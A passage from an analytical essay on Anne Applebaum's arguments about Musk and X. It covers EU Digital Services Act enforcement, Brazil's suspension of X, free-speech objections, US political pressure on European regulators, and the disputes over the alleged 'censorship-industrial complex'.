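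What Musk gave is harder to identify. Anyone may praise a party for free, and the law exempts ordinary contributions to political debate. The donation would therefore consist mainly of any extra reach X's algorithm provided, which only X's data could show. Eschmann writes that X had refused to hand over such data. The usual penalty, three times the donation's value, would also require proof that the AfD knew about the boost when it accepted the donation.

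There appears to be no public record of a result. Eschmann concedes that neither party law nor the DSA can stop interference before a vote, and that existing ideas for blocking it in advance would do disproportionate harm to democratic freedoms. This is a serious problem for Applebaum, who wrote that it is too late to act once voting has ended.

### The Commission's cases against X

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023, less than four months after the DSA's duties began to apply to it. In January 2025, eight days after the Weidel interview, the Commission demanded internal documents about X's feed algorithm and ordered the company to keep records of any changes for the rest of the year (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms*). Applebaum wrote in her essay that a "crunch point" was imminent.

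The European Commission took until December 2025 to reach the first decision. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) fined X €120 million for three breaches: €45 million for the blue tick, which misled users into thinking that X had checked who an account belonged to; €35 million for the advertising archive; and €40 million for obstructing researchers. Musk is personally liable for the fine together with three of his companies. The decision did not deal with whether the algorithm favoured anyone.

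Fabbri (2026) reports in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application for a tick. People searching the advertising archive had to choose one country and one advertiser, so they could not look up who had paid or discover a campaign they didn't already know about. Every report, even an empty one, took three minutes and 20 seconds because the search tool made exactly 100 checks at two-second intervals. French researchers found that the archive contained only 58 per cent of the advertisements a sample of users had seen. By May 2024, X had rejected 95.8 per cent of researchers' applications for data, some only because the applicants were based outside the EU.

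These findings support Applebaum's claim that social media companies "operate behind a curtain", at least for X. But the penalty was light. The Commission described each fine as a relatively small share of the turnover of the businesses Musk controls, and it took into account that this was the first such decision. The fines total about $137 million, less than a third of what Musk had spent on the American midterms by mid-October 2026.

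X has since promised changes under a plan that the Commission approved in July 2026. It will improve the archive's search tool, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop forbidding them to collect it automatically. A month before the approval, the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had called the plan insufficient, chiefly because of weak auditing. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) says it clarified several points in response. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and an outside audit will follow.

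X is also fighting the fine in court. Two X companies, their parent X.AI Holdings and Musk himself brought three separate cases on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises the parent company's eight arguments. Several are about who can be liable and whether the Commission gave the company proper notice and full access to its evidence. In two more, the company accuses the Commission of reading duties into the articles on advertising and research that the text doesn't contain. Free speech comes up in one of the eight, where the company argues that the Commission's reading of the rule on deceptive design conflicts with the DSA's aim of promoting free speech.

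The Commission began investigating X's feed algorithm, the issue closest to Applebaum's argument, in 2023 and does not seem to have published a decision on it in the three years since. On 26 January 2026 it extended the investigation to cover X's move to a ranking system based on Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, according to Help Net Security's *EU opens new investigation into Grok on X*.

On the same day, the Commission opened a new case about Grok itself, which had let users of X undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Her article appeared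 on 3 December 2026, before the Commission had decided the case. She argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the law over images so clearly illegal, it has little chance of enforcing it on disputed matters such as disinformation. Platforms also write their own risk reports, so how well they assess risks to elections depends heavily on each company's honesty.

### Brazil's suspension of X

Applebaum cites Brazil as a country that did enforce its law. In her account, a judge demanded that Musk comply with rules against misinformation and political extremism and forced X offline until he did. The judge, Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court, had ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. Musk called this censorship, refused, and closed the company's Brazilian office in August 2024. When X failed to name the local legal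 representative that Brazilian law requires, Moraes suspended the platform on 30 August. A panel of five judges, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the order. X then blocked the accounts, paid its fines and came back online on 8 October.

Brazil got results in under six weeks, while the Commission needed two years to impose a fine. But Brazil's suspension of X also silenced roughly 20 million users who had done nothing wrong. The suspension covered the last five weeks before the first round of local elections on 6 October, and Moraes threatened anyone who reached X through a virtual private network with a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000. The dispute was about removing accounts, often under sealed orders, so Brazil is an awkward model for Applebaum, who says illegal speech isn't the main problem.

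The DSA sets stricter conditions for a suspension. A court must order it, initially for four weeks, and the infringement must be causing serious harm and involve a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. Favouring one party in a feed would not come close to meeting these conditions.

### The free-speech objection

Critics of the DSA object above all to its vagueness. The law requires platforms to reduce negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes" but doesn't define those effects. Under its preamble, platforms should also pay particular attention to misleading content, much of which is legal. A company that faces a fine of up to 6 per cent of its turnover for doing too little has good reason to remove or demote lawful posts when in doubt. It faces no fine for being too cautious about a doubtful post, and a user whose post reaches fewer people may never find out.

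The Commission's role makes this worse, because a body run by politicians investigates, decides and sets the fine. On 12 August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Trump on X, Thierry Breton, the commissioner then responsible for the DSA, sent Musk a public letter reminding him of his legal duties and warning about the amplification of harmful content. The Commission said that Breton had not cleared the letter with its president. The letter had no legal effect, but a senior regulator had publicly warned a platform about an interview with a presidential candidate. Applebaum's supporters would surely object if a commissioner from a far-right party did the same to a newspaper.

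Republicans in the US House of Representatives go further. Brussels Signal's *EC interfered in elections across Europe and censors content, US Republicans say* (2026) describes a House Judiciary Committee report that accuses the Commission of repeatedly interfering in elections and of trying for a decade to control what people say online by pressuring platforms. The committee published thousands of pages of companies' internal documents and correspondence with European regulators. The committee is partisan, but its complaint about informal pressure deserves an answer, because when a platform gives in during a meeting, there is no decision for a court to review.

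American law also gives some support to the view that ranking posts is a form of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court compared a platform that selects and orders posts under its own rules to a newspaper editor, though it left open whether this applies to algorithms that only respond to users' behaviour. Two months later a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that made platforms report how they dealt with hate speech and disinformation. By that court's reasoning, even a duty to disclose can violate free speech, so Applebaum cannot answer the objection just by asking for transparency instead of removals.

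Her main reply is that freedom of speech "also means the right to receive information". People cannot judge what they read if they don't know why it reached them or who paid for it. She accuses Zuckerberg and J. D. Vance, now the US vice-president, of using "free speech" to mean a company's freedom to hide its practices from the public.

The European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights both protect the right she invokes, the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it. But they protect it mainly against state interference, and courts have not turned it into a general right to inspect a private company's algorithm. Her claim works better as a reason for passing a law than as a description of a right users already have.

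The fine against X supports her argument better, because X could correct all three breaches without deleting any posts. Tech Policy Press' *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe’s €120 Million X Decision* notes that the decision followed many months of exchanges between X and the Commission. The DSA also gives users some protection against platforms, which must explain why they removed a post and let the user appeal.

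Still, the law goes further than the transparency Applebaum asks for. In *The Myth of the “Censorship Industrial Complex”* (2026), she says one of the law's aims is to make online behaviour conform to existing legislation, which in some EU countries covers insults and hate speech that would be legal in the United States. The articles on advertising, data and feeds fit her argument well. The duty to reduce risks to public debate is much more open to abuse, and she doesn't say how she would limit it.

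The Commission has also been secretive about its own work. Fabbri notes that it treats the evidence in DSA cases as confidential by default. The House committee made the full decision against X public in January 2026, months before the Commission published it, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*. It is hard to defend the DSA as a way of opening up platforms when the Commission conceals how it applies the law.

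### Pressure from Washington

Vance tied the DSA to Europe's defence before he took office. In a September 2024 interview he complained about a European official's letter to Musk, evidently Breton's, which he wrongly described as a threat of arrest. If NATO wanted continued American support, he asked, "why don't you respect American values and respect free speech?" Applebaum calls this an unsubtle threat and says Europeans often repeat it. She expected Europe to have to choose between its alliance with the United States and control of its own elections.

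On 23 December 2025, less than three weeks after the fine, the US State Department barred Breton and four campaigners from the country. The campaigners were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who lead the German group HateAid. The department accused them of pressing American platforms to suppress American opinions. Applebaum, who has sat on the advisory panel of Melford's organisation, says the government was punishing people for their speech in the name of free speech. Von Hodenberg and Ballon called the ban "an act of repression". Ahmed, a British citizen, was already a permanent US resident, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining or deporting him.

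In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case at the EU's General Court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that a senior official accused the Commission of stretching its authority to reach American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission answered that it had plenty of evidence and would leave the decision to the court. It has not withdrawn the fine, and it opened the Grok case a month after the visa bans, so the pressure has not stopped enforcement. The published documents do not show whether the pressure has made the Commission slower or more lenient.

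Applebaum thought that Brazil, with weaker military and economic ties to the United States, might find it easier to resist US pressure. But in July 2025 Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods, citing court orders against American platforms as one reason. The US Treasury also imposed financial sanctions on Moraes, which it lifted that December.

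## Attacks on Applebaum and her answers

Trump's supporters were attacking Applebaum before she wrote about Musk and European elections. On 18 October 2024, less than three weeks before the American presidential election, *The Atlantic* published her article "Trump Is Speaking Like Hitler, Stalin, and Mussolini". Trump had called his opponents "vermin" and some illegal immigrants "animals". Applebaum argued that the three dictators had used such words to make people seem less than human, and that such language was new in modern American presidential campaigns.

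The Trump campaign, which Musk was by then helping to fund, called the article "fake news by a third-rate media outlet". The Russian state broadcaster RT quoted this in *CIA cutout-linked writer mocked for ‘Trump is Hitler’ hit piece*, which also criticized Applebaum for accusing Musk of weakness over the drone attack on Crimea. The journalist Glenn Greenwald joked that Trump's opponents had tried every insult for eight years and were now using all of them at once. These attacks are mostly ridicule, but Applebaum's headline made ridicule easy because it named three mass murderers, which suggests a comparison of deeds, though she was comparing words.

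Mike Benz, a former Trump official who campaigns against what he regards as online censorship, said Applebaum was on the board of "the most notorious CIA cut-out in US history". He meant the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), which gives grants to newspapers, unions and civic groups abroad. Applebaum did sit on its board, but Congress funds the NED openly. The accusation relies heavily on a 1991 remark by Allen Weinstein, one of the NED's founders, that much of its work was what the CIA had done covertly 25 years earlier. The remark is a reason to ask whose interests the NED serves, but it doesn't show that the CIA influenced Applebaum's articles.

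### Musk's quarrel with Sikorski

Musk aimed his insults in March 2025 at Applebaum's husband, Radosław Sikorski, although a post that mentioned her prompted one of them. On 9 March Musk wrote on X that Ukraine's whole front would collapse if he turned Starlink off. Poland was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's service, and Sikorski replied that it would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. TVP World's *Musk targets Polish FM again with new jibe* reports that Musk called him a "small man". Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, told Sikorski to be grateful, saying that without Starlink Russian troops would be on Poland's border.

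The next day Wojciech Pawelczyk, who calls himself "the biggest Trump supporter in Poland", posted that Sikorski was married to Applebaum and had close ties to Alex Soros, the son of George Soros. Musk answered, "Yup, he is a Soros puppet," according to Polskie Radio's *Republican congressman criticizes Musk after new attack on Polish FM* (2025). Pawelczyk had brought up Applebaum, and Musk's reply was only about Sikorski. The post included a picture of Sikorski with the younger Soros, which is not evidence that Soros controls Polish foreign policy. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, asked on CNN why an unelected White House official was humiliating an ally's foreign minister.

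During the same quarrel, Musk promised that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine, however much he disagreed with the country's policy. He kept them on, but the slowdown he imposed in October 2026 suggests that Sikorski was right to worry about depending on one supplier.

Musk and Sikorski argued again in late January 2026, when Sikorski asked why Musk didn't stop Russian forces from using Starlink for attacks. According to Nasha Niva's *Elon Musk called Radosław Sikorski a 'drooling idiot'* (2026), Musk called him a "drooling idiot" who didn't understand that Ukraine's own army relied on the system. Within weeks SpaceX agreed to cut off unregistered terminals, roughly what Sikorski had asked for.

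### The State Department's search for records

In March 2025, Darren Beattie, the acting under secretary of state for public diplomacy and the founder of a far-right website, asked for all the internal communications of the Global Engagement Center that concerned certain people and organisations, including Applebaum. The Center was a State Department office that tracked foreign propaganda. In January 2023 Musk had called it the "worst offender in US government censorship & media manipulation", as Fox Business reported in *Twitter boss Elon Musk accuses government agency of being 'worst offender'*.

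Congress let the Center close in December 2024. A speaker at a later U.S. House of Representatives hearing said the closure followed an investigation by the committee. A smaller office took over the Center's work, and Beattie shut that office down in April 2025.

Beattie's request ran to 11 pages and covered 39 people and 16 organisations, according to The Daily Beast's *Rubio's team launches witch hunt for staff who criticized Alex Jones*. Besides Applebaum, the request named Bill Gates, the anti-Trump conservative Bill Kristol, and Chris Krebs, the cybersecurity official who had denied Trump's claim that the 2020 election was stolen. MIT Technology Review disclosed the request on 1 May 2025. Applebaum later wrote that it had made her nervous, because "nobody wants to be on an enemies' list".

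Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, was also on the list. Her *Deep Lore, Digital Witch Hunts, and the Battle For Shared Reality* describes two other lists that Beattie attached. One included people on his own side, such as Benz, Donald Trump Jr., the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones and Beattie himself. The other contained search terms such as "January 6", "immigration", "brand safety" and "pepe the frog".

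Beattie presented the request as a transparency measure. A government may properly examine the work of an office that has been shut down, and Applebaum can hardly object to openness in principle, since she demands it from platforms. But Beattie was searching by name for critics of the president and for mentions of his own friends, which is a poor way to find out whether the office broke the law.

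### The censorship-industrial complex

Beattie was looking for evidence of the "censorship-industrial complex", critics' name for an alleged network of officials, researchers and companies that suppressed conservative speech. Type Investigations' *How ideas of a vast censorship network moved from the online fringe* (2026), produced with MIT Technology Review, traces how the idea spread. Margot Cleveland used the phrase in the conservative magazine *The Federalist* in February 2023. In March two journalists, Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger, testified to Congress about internal Twitter documents that Musk had given them. Posts about the idea peaked that month. Of the 13,475 accounts that posted or reposted about it, 71 per cent did so only once, while Benz did so more than 440 times.

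Musk therefore supplied much of the material used to support the theory. He gave writers he had chosen access to the company's records so that they could expose the previous management. X later rejected nearly all the researchers who applied for data under the DSA. This supports Applebaum's complaint that an owner decides what the public can learn about a platform.

Type Investigations calls the idea a conspiracy theory but concedes that it contains some truth. Platforms sometimes went too far. During the covid-19 pandemic they removed posts about the virus's origins, and parts of the federal government at times encouraged them to do so. In August 2024 Zuckerberg told Congress that Biden's officials had repeatedly pressed Facebook to take down covid posts, including jokes, and that he regretted not objecting more openly.

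### What Rogers released

Beattie's successor, Sarah Rogers, published the results of the search on 21 August 2026 in a thread of 19 posts on X. The results concerned the Election Integrity Partnership, a group led by Stanford University that tracked rumours about the 2020 election. It accepted tips from outsiders, recorded each case as a "ticket", and sometimes told platforms about posts that seemed to break their rules. Rogers wrote that the partnership "functioned as a government censorship-by-proxy operation" and that the Center was "heavily involved". She argued that the Center, whose mandate covered only foreign propaganda, had used universities to get Americans' posts removed.

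DiResta (2026) answers in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation* that most of this had been public for years. She helped lead the partnership and is defending her own work, but a Republican-led House committee published the Center's tickets in November 2023, so others can check what she says about them. The partnership handled 639 tickets, of which the Center submitted 15. Thirteen of those named a foreign state outlet or proxy, such as the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik. The partnership's analysts raised nine of the 15 with technology companies and did nothing about the other six. None of the 15 contained a request from the Center to remove anything.

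Rogers focused on one ticket, about leaked video calls in which left-wing activists and federal employees discussed what to do after the election. The Center's analyst had come across posts about the calls while looking for foreign propaganda. The analyst wrote that possible links to "U.S. persons" prevented further investigation, but that foreign media were likely to spread the material. Three days later, the analyst reported that Sputnik was spreading it.

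Rogers has a point here, because an official who wasn't allowed to investigate Americans' posts passed them to a group that was, which is the kind of workaround she alleges. But it is a single case, and she tried to make it look much larger by writing that the partnership had "tracked nearly half a million Tweets" about the calls. DiResta explains that the figure, 475,581, comes from a count researchers made after the election to measure how far the story had spread, and nobody had sent those posts to Twitter for removal.

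Applebaum responded in her September 2026 *Atlantic* article, comparing the theory to a soap bubble that vanishes at a touch. She says Rogers first offered the documents to Jennica Pounds, who posts on X as DataRepublican, but Pounds decided Rogers was a "Deep State" operative and refused to publish them. It then emerged that Pounds was secretly working for the Pentagon. Rogers also accused Daniel Kimmage, a former deputy head of the Center, of lying to Congress when he said it dealt with foreign disinformation, not American media. Applebaum says Rogers offered no proof.

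Nina Jankowicz, another researcher Rogers attacked in the thread, objected to the use of an official account against private citizens. In *Government By and For the Trolls* (2026), she calls it a smear campaign. Applebaum is more concerned with the damage done before the documents came out. She writes that the Center was the only American government body that openly debunked Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda, and that lawsuits closed or shrank several university projects. Five days after Rogers's thread, a State Department contractor advertised for an analyst to study foreign propaganda and disinformation.

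### What the courts decided

The documents support Applebaum on the Center, but she goes too far when she writes that a series of court cases "failed, spectacularly, to produce any evidence". Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users brought the most important of these cases against the Biden administration. A federal appeals court found in 2023 that the White House, the FBI and other agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by pressuring platforms. The court cleared the State Department, finding "no indication" that the Center's officials had flagged specific content for censorship.

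In June 2024, the Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri*. It held that the plaintiffs lacked the right to sue because they hadn't shown that officials caused the restrictions on their posts or were likely to do so again, so it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. The majority accepted that officials had played a role in at least some moderation decisions, but said that platforms also had their own reasons to moderate posts and often used their own judgement.

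The other cases are less useful for judging the wider theory. DiResta reports that in the summer of 2026 a court dismissed *Hines v. Stamos*, a suit against her and her colleagues, after years of evidence-gathering had failed to show that the partnership caused the removal of the plaintiffs' posts. Another court threw out a suit against the Center because the complaint was too muddled. The Trump administration settled a third, which conservative news sites had brought against the State Department. By then the government agreed with the plaintiffs, so the settlement is weak evidence of what the Center had done.

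Newly released emails complicate both sides' accounts. In May 2020 Mark Lenzi, a State Department official, listed more than a dozen Twitter accounts that he said the Russian government controlled. He wanted them passed "on to Twitter as disinformation accounts to be deleted", according to Raw Story's *'This occurred DURING Trump 45'* (2026). The FBI forwarded the matter to Twitter. No public evidence shows that Russia controlled any of the accounts, and the owner of one says Twitter never suspended it.

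Trump's appointees ran every agency involved, which doesn't fit a plot by Biden's officials. Applebaum denied only that the Biden administration had censored people on a large scale, so the emails don't contradict her. They do show that a government official tried to have accounts deleted with little justification, and calling the whole subject a myth makes such cases easier to overlook. More records are still coming out. In late November 2026 the government published over 2,000 pages on efforts against disinformation at USAID, its former aid agency, according to CBS News' *USAID documents reveal agency's push to control "disinformation"*.

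### The Global Disinformation Index

Applebaum is more vulnerable to criticism over her place on the advisory panel of the Global Disinformation Index. The Index, a British organisation, gave advertising companies a confidential list of news sites to avoid. In December 2022 it named the ten American sites it considered riskiest. Nearly all were conservative or libertarian, among them the *New York Post* and *Reason*. The ten it considered safest included *The New York Times* and the left-leaning HuffPost. In 2024 the British site UnHerd reported that the Index had marked it down for publishing writers critical of transgender politics.

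A site that loses advertising may have to close, so the Index could threaten sites that were publishing lawful opinion, even though it did not remove anyone's articles. Its definition of disinformation covered "adversarial narratives", which can include accurate statements that the raters think harmful. In 2015 Applebaum had proposed independent accuracy ratings for websites, and the Index shows how easily such ratings can become political judgements. Its secrecy is also hard to reconcile with her demand that platforms explain why some material reaches people and some doesn't.

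American public money paid for part of the Index's work. The Global Engagement Center gave it $100,000 in 2021, and the NED funded it until February 2023, when the NED withdrew because its mandate doesn't cover American media. Applebaum was on the NED's board at the time. There is no public evidence that she rated any site, but she had advised the Index, which critics place at the centre of the alleged complex. Readers of an article that calls the complex a myth ought to know this. Her newsletter post about the article mentions Beattie's list but not the Index.

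Critics make the broader charge that disinformation researchers steered platforms towards removing lawful speech. The Stanford partnership's figures give this charge limited support. Platforms took no visible action on 65 per cent of the links the partnership reported, labelled 21 per cent and removed 13 per cent. DiResta says the removals were mostly of clear violations, such as phishing and fake official accounts, and that the First Amendment protects the researchers' reports. She is right that private researchers may complain to a company, but the arrangement is harder to defend when a government office supplies some of the complaints, even if the researchers assess each one themselves.

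### Her marriage to a minister

Applebaum's marriage creates a real conflict of interest on some of her subjects. Poland pays for Starlink in Ukraine and held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council in the first half of 2025, when she was urging Europe to stand up to Musk. Readers may reasonably want any article of hers about Musk, Ukraine or European regulation to remind them of the marriage.

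But the marriage doesn't explain her views. She was criticizing Facebook in 2015, and her article on Starlink and Crimea appeared three months before Sikorski returned to the foreign ministry. Her arguments about algorithms and campaign spending rest on facts that others can check. Pawelczyk's post instead used the marriage as a sign that Sikorski belonged to a suspect circle. It didn't identify anything Applebaum had got wrong.

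### Fear of reprisals

In her essay on Europe, Applebaum reported that two people advising the Commission on its case against X would speak only off the record, because they feared reprisals. Readers can't question anonymous advisers or judge their motives, but the fear is easy to believe, because the State Department imposed its visa bans ten months after the essay. Rogers wrote that people who spend their careers "fomenting censorship of American speech" were "unwelcome on American soil", according to The UnPopulist's *A Banner Year for Domestic and Global Censorship by the US*.

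Americans in the field had already faced investigations, lawsuits and threats. DiResta says that Stanford spent at least a million dollars responding to investigations and lawsuits. Jankowicz had resigned in 2022 as head of a new government board on disinformation, which never met. She left three weeks after its launch, citing personal attacks and physical threats.
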